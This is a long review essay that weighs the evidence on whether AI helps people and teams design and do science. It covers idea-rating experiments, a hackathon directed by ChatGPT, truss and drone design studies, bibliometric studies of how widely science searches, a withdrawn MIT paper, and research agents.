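An answer of about 100 words favours whoever can connect distant subjects quickly, and it leaves out the stage where the parts of a design turn out to conflict. Nobody can test whether a paragraph about plastic waste would work. This seriously limits both 2026 experiments as evidence about design, but it is a weaker objection to the view as a whole. In the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, answers were right or wrong, and people still lowered the accuracy of an AI that was better than they were. AI has also produced long pieces of new mathematics that others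 can check.

Raters may also reward the way AI writes. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals from human-AI and human-human teams. An AI judge preferred the human-AI proposals, but human judges saw no significant advantage in them. An experiment that relies on AI to rate ideas may therefore find a benefit that human readers would not. Both of the 2026 experiments on AI teams used human raters.

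As a further precaution, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea, human or AI, into about 100 words of plain prose without jargon or brand names before the rating. Rewriting cannot remove every difference, and a model might describe ideas like its own more clearly than human ones. But a general preference for AI prose should have raised usefulness scores too, and those were almost equal for human and AI ideas. The raters also judged originality against a pool in which only about 7% of the ideas came from people, so the human ideas should have stood out if the AI ones had all sounded alike.

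### Knowledge that the AI does not have

The problems in these experiments didn't require knowledge of a particular company. A real product team knows which supplier is unreliable and why an earlier version failed, and much of this isn't written in any document that someone could give to an AI. People using AI might do better than AI alone on a real team's problems, since they would have the advantage on part of the task.

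An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. shows how to write a problem that requires company knowledge. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of employees to plan how their own department should adopt AI. To prevent generic answers, every item had to contain a number or name something specific, such as a system, a dataset or a person with a stake in the plan. But all 388 employees had Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and no plan came from Copilot alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the employees' knowledge added. Adding an AI-only group would cost almost nothing, at Gap or at P&G. Until someone does, the claim that people are still needed for their company knowledge is plausible but untested.

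### Carrying the idea out

The strongest evidence against judging AI by its ideas comes from a study in which people carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for studies of language technology. Each was randomly assigned an idea from either a human expert or an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details but not the central method. Expert reviewers then scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

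Before anyone carried them out, the AI's ideas scored 5.4 overall and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0, a significantly larger drop for the AI's ideas. The AI's ideas had an expected effectiveness of 6.0, but the reviewers rated their actual results 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. With only 43 projects, the final lead of the human ideas could be due to chance, but the experiment does show that the AI's ideas lost their initial advantage once they were carried out.

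In this study, the scores experts gave proposals before the work was done were only weakly related to the scores afterward, so they were a poor guide to which proposals would succeed. This matters for every experiment in which raters score written proposals, including those at P&G. It also suggests that people are useful for finding out that an idea does not work. Whether people are needed for this depends on the field. Si and colleagues cite AI systems that already carry out machine-learning studies from the idea to the finished paper, and such a system could test and discard its own bad ideas. A new kettle still needs a person to build and test it. That person could do the work while the AI makes the choices, as happened when a student hackathon team used ChatGPT.

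## Do the gains hold on hard or changing engineering design problems?

In the experiments so far, raters mostly judged ideas on paper. Engineering problems allow more direct measurement, because researchers can measure how far a launcher fires a dart or use a computer to calculate how far a drone would fly. An engineering design is also a list of parts and sizes, so researchers can calculate how different two designs are without depending on how someone worded them. The drawback is that the main experiments on hard or changing engineering problems came before ChatGPT, and their AI systems could do only one kind of task.

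### The team that took orders from ChatGPT

The student hackathon, described in *ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2025), did use a language model. Six teams of two spent 48 hours in a university workshop in Norway in October 2023, building a free-standing device to shoot a foam dart as far as possible. Five teams were master's students in mechanical engineering who made their own decisions. The sixth team, two new PhD students, had agreed to make no decisions themselves. ChatGPT chose the designs and told them what to build, and they told it how each prototype performed. All but a few of their prompts went to GPT-4, and the rest went to GPT-3.5.

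The winning students shot the dart 37.7 metres. The team directed by ChatGPT came second with 14.8 metres, and the other four managed 8.1, 6.6, 5.1 and 0.06 metres. This is weak evidence because only one team was directed by AI and each team had a single shot. A team no better or worse than the others would finish in the top two of six one time in three.

The chat log is more informative than the ranking because it shows how ChatGPT responded to a setback. ChatGPT proposed five ways to launch the dart and started with compressed air, which the winning team also used. When the builders reported that their pump was broken and the parts they had found did not fit together, it switched to a spring after one attempt. It did not look for a way to make the parts fit, although the workshop had 3D printers and ChatGPT suggested using such equipment at other times. Ege and colleagues think an experienced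 designer would have treated the setback as a problem to solve.

The spring launcher reached 12 metres and then stopped improving, so the organisers had the team ask ChatGPT for a different idea. It proposed elastic bands, which shot the dart off course, and the team went back to the spring for the final. The third-placed team had built almost the same launcher, with a spring in an aluminium tube that was released when a motor pulled out a pin. The difference between the two teams' distances, 14.8 and 8.1 metres, therefore came from details of construction, where the PhD students' skill may have mattered as much as ChatGPT's instructions.

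ChatGPT also searched less widely than its first list suggested. It had mentioned a gravity-driven launcher and a spinning one, but it had the team build only the three types that recurred across the teams. Others in the hackathon tried helium balloons and a paper aeroplane. The paper aeroplane flew only 5.1 metres, so the wider search didn't help here.

In this one project, ChatGPT was good at listing concepts and explaining why a spring buckled, but bad at deciding when to give up on a concept. The 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group staff, the source of the term "jagged frontier", also found that GPT-4's usefulness varied by task. Those consultants could overrule GPT-4, whereas the two builders in Norway could not overrule ChatGPT, so their result is closer to that of an AI working alone, with people carrying out its decisions, than to that of a team using AI.

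### An assistant that hurt the best bridge designers

Controlled experiments with more teams used older AI. *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) compared remote teams with and without a deep-learning assistant, a program trained on earlier design work. The teams designed trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up many bridges, and the researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through. Before the change, the assistant improved weak teams' early results. It worsened strong teams' results both before and after the change. According to *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary by the Carnegie Mellon University lab that ran the study, teams with AI did better overall than unaided teams at first, then did the same or worse.

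The simplest explanation is that the assistant was only average. Raina's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, describes it as trained to imitate average designers. If its suggestions would score 6 out of 10 and every team follows them for half of its decisions, a weak team that would score 4 alone scores about 5, and a strong team that would score 8 alone scores about 7. After the problem changes, the assistant's suggestions still suit the old one, so the weak team loses its gain.

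The researchers disagree about how good the assistant was. McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023), in *Focus and Modality*, write that the AI designed bridges better than people did, and that the better designers became lethargic and relied on it too much. But Raina summarizes the 2019 paper they cite for the AI's ability as producing "human-level designs". Raina's account fits the results better, because if the AI had been clearly better than the strong teams, copying it should have helped them, at least until the problem changed.

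Other explanations concern the people. Carnegie Mellon's summary says that strong teams suffered from cognitive overload (too much to attend to at once) and misplaced confidence, and Raina's adds a poor interface. The lab's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a different study, in which participants designed a truss with a highly competent AI. The lab concludes that designers often misjudge the AI's ability or their own, so they accept or reject its suggestions at the wrong times. It also found that people blame themselves for the AI's mistakes, lose confidence and then rely on the AI more.

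These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for over-reliance among the best designers is mixed. Raina also lists a study that disguised some AI teammates as people. Average designers overestimated the AI's skill, while strong designers placed more trust in humans. Vaccaro and colleagues also found, by pooling experiments, that people who were better than the AI usually gained from its help. Most of those experiments involved one decision at a time, but designing a truss takes a long series of connected moves, and checking a suggestion at each one might hurt a good designer more than the suggestions help.

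Truss-designing AI improved soon afterwards. Raina reports that a 2021 system did 200% better than average people, both on the original problem and on a version it had not seen. The earlier assistant may therefore have harmed strong teams only because it was weaker than they were. This is a guess, because nobody tested the same teams with the better system.

### Designing a drone with AI or without

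Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021), in *When faced with increasing complexity*, tested individuals on problems that became steadily harder. They randomly assigned 71 students from 18 American universities to design drones online, 38 with AI and 33 without. One person in the AI group did not submit drones as instructed, leaving 37. Most of the students had limited engineering design experience, and nearly all said they were not professional drone builders.

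Everyone started from the same basic drone and could add, remove or resize batteries, rotors and wings. The website then calculated the drone's range, speed, payload and cost. The AI suggested several complete drones near the current design, each the best on one of those four measures. They came from a collection generated and improved over many rounds by a recurrent neural network, an older type of AI that builds a design one symbol at a time.

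Participants had two 20-minute sessions to meet five objectives in a fixed order. The first required only a certain range or payload, such as flying 20 miles. By the fourth, a drone had to meet four limits at once, for example flying 18 miles with 15 pounds at 10 miles per hour for no more than $4,000. The fifth cut the budget to $3,500. The design space is rugged, like that of the bicycle frame, because a bigger battery adds range but also weight and cost.

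### Measuring how far a drone is from the others

Song and colleagues used two measures of distance, both based on the similarity *S* between two drones. To calculate *S*, they turned each drone into a list of numbers recording which part sits at each point of a grid and how big it is, then took the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they share nothing. Song and colleagues rotated one drone by quarter turns and kept the highest value, so that a drone turned sideways would not count as a new design.

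A drone's exploration score is its distance from the starting drone, and its novelty score is its average distance from the *N* − 1 other drones:

$$\text{exploration}_i = 1 - S_{i,\text{basic}}, \qquad \text{novelty}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij} .$$

In an invented example, two numbers describe each drone: its rotor size and its wing size. The starting drone has rotors of size 5 and no wings. One designer submits it unchanged, and three others submit the same drone as each other, with smaller rotors and large wings.

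| Drone | Rotor size | Wing size | Exploration | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (one designer) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Winged (three designers) | 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The similarity between the two designs is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, so the winged drones score 0.40 for exploration. Their novelty is low because each is compared with two copies of itself. The drone whose designer changed nothing has the highest novelty.

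The measures have a bias that may favour the AI. If a designer enlarges every part in the same proportion, the angle stays the same and the new drone counts as identical to the old one, whereas adding a pair of wings always changes the angle. The AI mostly offered new layouts, while designers without AI spent more of their effort resizing parts, which the scores may undervalue.

### A wider search that was no faster

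Designers with AI submitted a larger number of distinct drones (0.55 SD more) and distinct layouts (0.98 SD more). Their drones were further from the starting drone on the first three objectives, with the biggest gap on the second, and were more novel on the second and third. Quality was also higher on the first three objectives. Song and colleagues defined it as range times speed times payload divided by cost.

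Designers with AI weren't faster, however. On the first objective, they used fewer actions per drone but took about as much time as those without AI, and on the second, they were slower. Both groups rated their mental workload similarly.

The records of each step show that the wider search came from the AI's suggestions, which changed the drones much more than people's own edits did. People's own changes were about equally large in both groups. When the AI offered a distant design, people continued from there in their usual small steps. Someone who can no longer improve a design through small changes needs a distant alternative, but part of the gain may come simply from the advice to add wings. The AI's drones tended to have more wings, and drones with more wings scored higher in both groups. An instruction sheet that told everyone to try wings might have narrowed the gap considerably.

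The novelty scores are weaker evidence of collective diversity than they appear, because Song and colleagues calculated novelty over both groups together. Many designers without AI stayed near the starting drone, so a drone could score well just by differing from theirs. On the paper's map of all the submissions, the AI group's drones mostly fill one region. All 37 people in that group drew on the same collection of suggestions, and comparing drones within each group would show whether AI made their drones more alike or less.

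### Whether the advantage shrank on the hardest objectives

Song and colleagues conclude that AI helped most on moderately hard objectives and less on very hard ones. Only two people, one with AI and one without, met all of the first four objectives, and nobody met the fifth. On the fourth objective, the two groups no longer differed clearly in exploration or novelty, as scores had fallen in the group with AI and risen in the group without it.

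The conclusion is weaker for quality. The AI group's advantage was 0.66 SD on the third objective and 0.68 SD on the fourth, so it did not shrink. It lost statistical significance (p = 0.003 on the third objective, p = 0.061 on the fourth) because far fewer drones got that far. It is also unclear whether the AI group's lead in the number of drones that met the fourth objective was significant, because the paper reports p = 0.036 but Z = 1.05, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. The quality tests, unlike the tests on counts, treat drones by the same designer as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

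Everyone met the objectives in the same order, so practice increased along with difficulty. Song and colleagues suggest that AI was less valuable by the hardest objectives because of what the unaided designers had learned. If so, AI would still help a beginner who went straight to the hard problem. The people who reached the fourth objective were also the better designers in each group, and the truss experiment suggests that better designers gain less from this kind of help.

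Like many of these experiments, this one had no AI-only group. Adding one would only require searching the AI's collection for drones that met each objective. If the collection already contained a drone that met the fifth and hardest objective, people had limited the results there; otherwise, the AI had no solution to give them.

### Six people running a fleet

*Data on the design and operation of drones* (Zhang, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) describes a team version hosted on the same website, with 264 participants in 44 teams of six, half with AI advisers. Managers and specialists in business, drone design and operations had to design drones, plan delivery routes and choose customers to earn the most profit. Each knew only part of the problem and could communicate only by text chat. Between the two 20-minute sessions, the researchers changed, without warning, who could talk to whom.

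*Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that teams with AI performed better, adapted better to the disruption and explored more of the design space. It says AI let people "think more and act less". It attributes this to "appropriately interfaced AIs", which suggests that the tool's design mattered as well as its ability.

*Communication in AI-Assisted Teams During an Interdisciplinary Drone Design Problem* (Gyory, Song and colleagues, 2021) found that teams with AI sent 156 messages on average and unaided teams sent 137, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams with AI sent clearly more during almost all of the second session, after the disruption. They also used more words overall, 512 against 409 for unaided teams, not counting common words such as "the". The AI did some of the calculation, which apparently gave members more time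 to tell each other what they knew.

However, the operations specialists used their AI 42 times, while the design specialists used theirs only 14 times. The operations AI planned routes with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under fixed limits. Much of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from good route planning, and little from AI help with the design itself. Good route planning is useful to a delivery company, but it is weak evidence that AI helps teams design better drones. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two tools because teams got both or neither.

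### Two AI partners in place of two people

In *Adaptation Through Communication*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024) made AI part of the team, rather than an adviser to a full team as in the fleet experiment. They compared teams of five people with teams of three people and two AI partners, which could act without being asked. Halfway through, they changed the market so much that the teams faced a different problem, one the AI partners had not been specifically trained for.

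The mixed teams, with three people instead of five, earned about as much profit as the all-human teams in both sessions. After the problem changed, the mixed teams had more trouble with coordination and communication. According to McComb and colleagues, their human members also had to work somewhat harder and sent more messages to their AI partners, restating the new problem in a form the AI could handle.

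McComb and colleagues suggest that two specialists with the same skills spend effort on agreeing with each other, and that an AI partner avoids this. This is another example of process loss, and it raises doubt about what the AI contributed. The experiment had no teams of three people without AI, so it can't rule out that such teams would have matched five people, in which case the AI partners added nothing. That may be unlikely when each person has a separate job. A finding that two kinds of team "perform similarly" also means little without a margin of error, because a small experiment can miss a considerable difference.

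McComb and colleagues describe an experiment on the same platform in which either a person or an AI managed a team by watching its chat and actions and sending advice from a fixed list, such as a suggestion to communicate more. Teams did equally well under both. Because the person could send only advice from the same list, the result shows that AI can choose from preset advice, but not that it can replace a good manager.

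### Why AI hurt truss teams and helped drone teams

The same circle of researchers, mainly at Carnegie Mellon and Penn State, ran all four experiments, so differences between laboratories probably do not explain the different results. The experiments differed in what the AI did and in what changed.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What changed partway | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truss teams | Guided the design in real time | The problem | Weak teams better at first, strong teams worse |
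| Individual drone designers | Offered complete drones | Nothing, but the objectives got harder | Better on three objectives, unclear on the fourth |
| Drone-fleet teams | Offered drones and planned routes | Who could talk to whom | Better |
| Mixed drone-fleet teams | Replaced two of five people | The market | Similar profit with fewer people |

A change of problem may remove AI's benefit without being what makes AI harmful. An AI trained on one problem gives bad advice on another, which could explain why the assistant hurt truss teams after their problem suddenly changed. In the drone-fleet experiment, the disruption affected only the chat channels, so the AI's drones and routes were as good afterwards as before. But the assistant also hurt strong truss teams before the change, and the mixed teams studied by Xu and colleagues kept up even though their problem changed.

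The quality of the advice is a better explanation. The truss assistant imitated average designers, whereas the drone AI offered the best designs from a long automated search, and linear programming finds better routes than most people could in 20 minutes. Following advice does little harm to strong designers when it is better than what they would come up with themselves.

The division of work probably mattered too. A route planner does a whole job for someone, and the result is easy to check because the website calculates the profit. The truss assistant commented on decisions the designers were making, so they had to judge its suggestions while doing their own work. In the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, synergy was also more common when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. But these experiments differ in several ways at once, and no experiment has varied only the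 quality of the advice or only the division of work.

### Newer models

More recent studies cover parts of the question. In *An Empirical Study Measuring the Effects of Generative AI*, 60 engineering undergraduates planned the sustainable redevelopment of a site on their campus. Some listed the project's constraints with generative AI and others without it, and then all of them developed ideas without AI. The group that had used AI found more constraints and later came up with more ideas related to environmental sustainability. Brain scans also indicated that this group used less mental effort in both stages, including the one without AI.

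The benefit lasted after the AI was gone, which is encouraging for problems that change, since a designer who understands the constraints can presumably adapt better. But the students worked as individuals, and nobody built or simulated their concepts. Counting ideas about sustainability also doesn't show that a design would work. The students' lower effort could mean that AI made the problem clearer or that they thought less about it.

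*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) studies something closer to team search. Groups of people, of agents running Google's Gemini 2.5, or of both searched for good solutions to a creative task. Mixed groups did better than all-human and all-AI groups and reached high-value solutions sooner, and both the people and the agents behaved differently in mixed groups. A further experiment found a similar effect at a lower level of performance. The paper concludes that part of the advantage comes simply from combining members who search differently.

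This is rare evidence of human-AI synergy in a group using a current type of model, and it suggests that groups may avoid the narrowing AI causes if people remain part of the search. The task was not an engineering problem, though. In a rugged design space, such as designing drones that must be cheap, fast and strong at once, a group that agrees early may settle on a local optimum well below the best design.

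### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would give teams an engineering problem whose designs a simulator can score, and use a current language model that can run the simulator. It would need the two-by-two design, plus AI-alone and nominal-group conditions. The AI-alone condition matters most on hard problems, where the earlier experiments cannot show whether the person or the AI limited performance.

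To separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice, researchers could have some teams start with the hardest objective and others with the easiest. Half the teams would face a sudden change in the problem while the other half carried on as before, to distinguish a loss caused by the change from one caused by tiredness. To test whether AI hurts strong teams, researchers should measure each team's skill on a separate task before giving it AI, because a team's score with AI reflects both its skill and the AI's effect.

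Such an experiment would also have to be larger than the earlier ones. With 22 teams per group, as in the drone-fleet experiment, the chance of detecting an effect reaches 80% only if the effect is about 0.85 SD or more. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD takes about 64 teams per group, or 384 people per group in teams of six. Using pairs would reduce that to 128 people, but researchers would learn less about coordination in bigger teams.

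Finally, researchers should build a few of the winning designs. A simulator leaves out couplings that don't fit and darts that fly crooked, and these problems determined how far the darts went in the Norwegian workshop.

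## Does AI widen the search for new scientific knowledge?

The drone and truss experiments gave people a problem and measured how widely they searched for an answer. Scientists also choose their problems, so AI could widen or narrow research by changing what they decide to study. The evidence on this is mostly observational. Researchers compare published papers that used AI with papers that did not, without assigning scientists to either group.

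### Gains for the scientists who use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024 preprint) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 1980 to 2025. About 311,000 of the papers, or 0.75%, used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

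Some of this gap may arise because prolific scientists are more likely to be counted as AI users. The career comparison counted anyone with at least one AI paper. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, about 20% of scientists with 30 papers would qualify, against 2% of those with three. AI users would then be more prolific on average even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage in papers and citations held when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which answers part of this objection.

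Hao and colleagues counted a paper as using AI if a language model judged from its title and abstract that it used AI methods. The model's judgments agreed well with those of human experts. The study divides the years into eras of machine learning (to 2014), deep learning (2015 to 2022) and generative AI (from 2023). The most common methods were programs that sort data into categories, programs that recognize images, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that many people would not call AI. A chemist who asked ChatGPT for ideas but never mentioned it would count as not using AI. The study is therefore mainly about software that classifies and predicts, and Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary.

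### A smaller range of topics

The headline result is that AI papers cover a 4.63% smaller range of topics. To measure this, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre *c* of each batch, and took the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_{i} \lVert p_i - c \rVert .$$

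Across 1,000 draws per field, AI papers had the smaller median extent in all six fields. They also had the smaller extent in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Because the measure depends on one paper per batch, it can mislead, as two invented batches of four papers show.

| | Distances from the centre | Average distance | Knowledge extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 3, 3, 4, 9 | 4.75 | 9 |
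| Batch 2 | 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6.75 | 8 |

Batch 1 has the larger extent, even though most of its papers sit close together. But outliers probably don't explain the real result, because AI papers also had lower entropy, a measure of how evenly papers spread over the space.

The fixed batch size is a bigger problem. A thousand AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand others, but this does not show that science as a whole covers a narrower range than it would have without AI. If AI users publish three times as many papers, their total range could be wider even though the papers in each thousand are more alike. And if those papers came on top of everything scientists would have written anyway, the total range could not have shrunk. The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics therefore goes beyond what was measured.

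The abstract also reports that AI reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%, but the study measured engagement through citations. If five later papers cite the same original paper, they make ten possible pairs, and the engagement score is the share of those pairs in which one paper cites the other. That share was 22% lower when the original paper used AI. Pairs that did not cite each other were usually further apart in subject than pairs that did, but the closest of them were much closer than any pair that did, which suggests that some groups were doing overlapping work without knowing it. UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities* calls these popular topics "lonely crowds" and suggests rewarding research in areas with little data.

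### Whether AI caused the narrowing

AI needs data, and Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data is plentiful. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference to where they cluster. AI may draw scientists away from questions with little data. Or it may be that only scientists already working in data-rich areas could use AI, and nobody changed topic. The second explanation might apply to any specialized tool. Papers that rely on electron microscopes presumably cover less ground than papers in general, but few people would say that the microscope narrowed science.

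Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The randomized experiments in which AI made people's stories and toy ideas more alike make a causal link more plausible. But participants in those experiments used chatbots for an hour or less, and most of the AI used in the 41.3 million papers could not suggest ideas.

### Unusual papers on familiar subjects

A second study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026), seems to point the other way. It compared 697,551 AI papers with 430,165 others, all published between 2004 and 2024. A paper counted as highly novel if it was among the top 10% in its field for citing journals that papers rarely cite together. After adjustment for field, year, team size and similar factors, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be highly novel. They were also 5 points more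 likely to introduce a phrase that later papers reused, and about 9 points more likely to be among the most cited.

The first of these gains is less impressive than it looks. A paper that applies image recognition to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, so its references look unusual whatever it discovers. Ding and colleagues say the gain may be partly, or even largely, mechanical, and their results by type of AI use support this. Papers that applied an existing AI model had the most unusual references but were the least likely of the AI papers to introduce a new phrase. Papers that adapted a model to a scientific problem introduced the most new phrases.

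Ding and colleagues measured how unusual each paper is, while Hao and colleagues measured how much papers differ from one another, so both findings can be right. For example, a thousand papers that each apply image recognition to a different kind of cell will all have unusual references but resemble each other.

The third study gives reason to doubt that the narrowing has much to do with AI. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) randomly sampled 47,959 articles from six fields, including computer science and the humanities. They measured how far apart the topics within each paper were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and this breadth fell by 0.014, a small but steady decline, while the variety of works that papers cited stayed the same or rose slightly.

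None of this changed systematically after 2022. Across 83 subfields, papers did not narrow faster in those where AI had been more common before 2019. The margin of error is about a third of the total decline from 2010 to 2022, so a large effect of AI on single papers is unlikely, but the comparison could have missed a small one. AI could also have affected how much papers differ from one another, which Nee and colleagues did not measure.

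The three studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Both studies that compared AI papers with other papers found that AI papers receive more citations. None of the three found that scientists now draw on a narrower range of sources. The search has narrowed only in the subjects that papers cover, and Nee and colleagues show that part of this narrowing began well before ChatGPT.

### Scientists who moved into new fields

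The best evidence of a wider search comes from tracking scientists' careers rather than papers. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and about a fifth more than the earlier trend predicted. Papers in the major fields also became less concentrated on a few topics, whereas we would expect more concentration if language models were leading scientists to study the same questions.

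Zheng and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of each paper. Scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing worked in more fields than similar scientists whose papers did not. This gap existed before ChatGPT and widened afterward, so scientists who explore more fields may have been quicker to take up AI. Publishing more papers also makes a scientist look broader. Nee and colleagues found that each scientist's range of topics had grown by 2023–2025, but the increase was about half as large, and no longer clear, when they counted just each person's last ten works. Zheng and colleagues still found an increase after adjusting for the number of papers, so higher output is probably not the whole explanation.

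### Smaller teams

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI had fewer authors, with an average of 5.6 compared with 6.9 for other papers. About two-thirds of the difference was due to having fewer junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project. The finding mostly concerns older AI, and the difference may reflect the kind of work involved, since analysing an existing dataset takes fewer people than running a laboratory.

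Several studies look for a change after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) used a database of over 300 million works. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but after the release the decline slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The change was largest in fields such as engineering, business and computer science, where a language model can do more of a coauthor's work. There was no change in chemistry and physics, where people have to run instruments. The engineering result is doubtful because individual engineers became no more likely to publish alone.

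Matsui also found that solo papers written after 2022 covered a 23% narrower range of subject matter than co-authored papers from the same period, and had moved no further from their authors' earlier work. This fits the view that AI can replace some of a colleague's labour, but it suggests that people who work alone may also lose the colleague's range of knowledge. However, both groups of papers date from after 2022, so the gap does not show that solo papers have become narrower.

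Teams that remain seem to be dividing their work more sharply. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analysed 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that lists what each author did. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend, especially in developing the idea, carrying out the work and writing. Each person also did a narrower set of tasks. The change was much smaller in established teams than in teams whose members had never worked together, perhaps because habits are hard to break.

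In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied 144,930 papers and found that those with stronger signs of AI writing had smaller teams, though the link was weaker in the Nature journals. Nee and colleagues found no clear sign that team size changed differently in subfields where AI was already common.

AI users probably work in somewhat smaller teams, but none of these studies shows that AI is the reason, or that the smaller teams are better or worse at finding things. Only one study addresses whether a mix of people widens the search. *Embedding or bridging?* (Fu and Ding, 2026) classified 489,409 papers on AI in science by their authors' departments. Papers with authors from different departments combined a wider range of knowledge, particularly when computing groups were involved, but their research problems were hardly more novel. Drawing on wider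 knowledge did not reliably lead to more citations either.

### A research sprint with AI

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, by two researchers at Microsoft, describes what happened inside teams during one afternoon of work, which publication records cannot show. Twelve applied AI researchers from the same organization volunteered and split into three teams of four. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper on tracking how a research idea develops and finding the gaps in it. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, while a silent observer took notes.

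AI produced material faster than any of the three teams could check it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded that a team accepted the output once and modified it five times, with no decision recorded for the other 27. Two teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One stopped using AI to design its experiment, the step where a mistake would have been hardest to undo.

The second difficulty was putting the work together. Members worked in private sessions with their own AI, and in one team Claude wrote a summary so full of unexplained acronyms that the other members struggled to follow it. Another team sat idle while waiting for someone to choose a dataset. Such process loss is ordinary in teams, but AI may have made it worse by giving each person more output for the others to read. When asked what they would change, the teams wanted to do the stages one after another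 instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

Meanwhile, an AI system working alone on the same problem produced a complete draft. Nobody scored that draft or the teams' work for quality, so the sprint can't fully support the paper's full title, which ends "The AI Worked. The Research Didn't". No team worked without AI, so the problems could equally have come from the deadline. The three teams also came from one organization and worked in one session, which makes them closer to one observation than to three. The sprint can suggest what to measure, such as how much AI output a team checks, but it provides little evidence of how common these problems are or whether they would persist over a project lasting months.

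### The materials study that MIT disowned

This subject lacks the experiment it needs, though for about six months economists seemed to have it. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with the largest gains going to the best scientists.

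In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It did not explain publicly what was wrong. The paper deserves no weight as evidence that AI helps laboratories or that it fails to, and any review that relied on it needs to be redone without it. The episode also shows how hard it is to check a study that rests on one company's private data, even when its design looks good.

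### AI agents that propose research

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested AI working without people. They generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent designs and five models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four fairly small open models). Each agent started from five recent papers and was told to propose something new. Within a research area, the AI ideas were 7.5% closer to one another than human papers were, and GPT-5.4's were the closest of all. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers did.

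The set-up probably explains part of the gap. An agent that combines five papers will tend to produce something between them, whereas a later human paper needed to cite only one of the five to be included in the comparison. Still, the agents mostly extended what they had read, even though they were instructed to produce something novel.

In theory, such narrowing may depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only when AI can cross large gaps.

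### Mathematics and algorithms in 2026

Tang and Yang found that AI ideas were more alike than human papers in every one of the twelve fields they studied except mathematics. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, the two fields with the strongest evidence that AI can reach new knowledge.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, roughly one in eleven of those it tried. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

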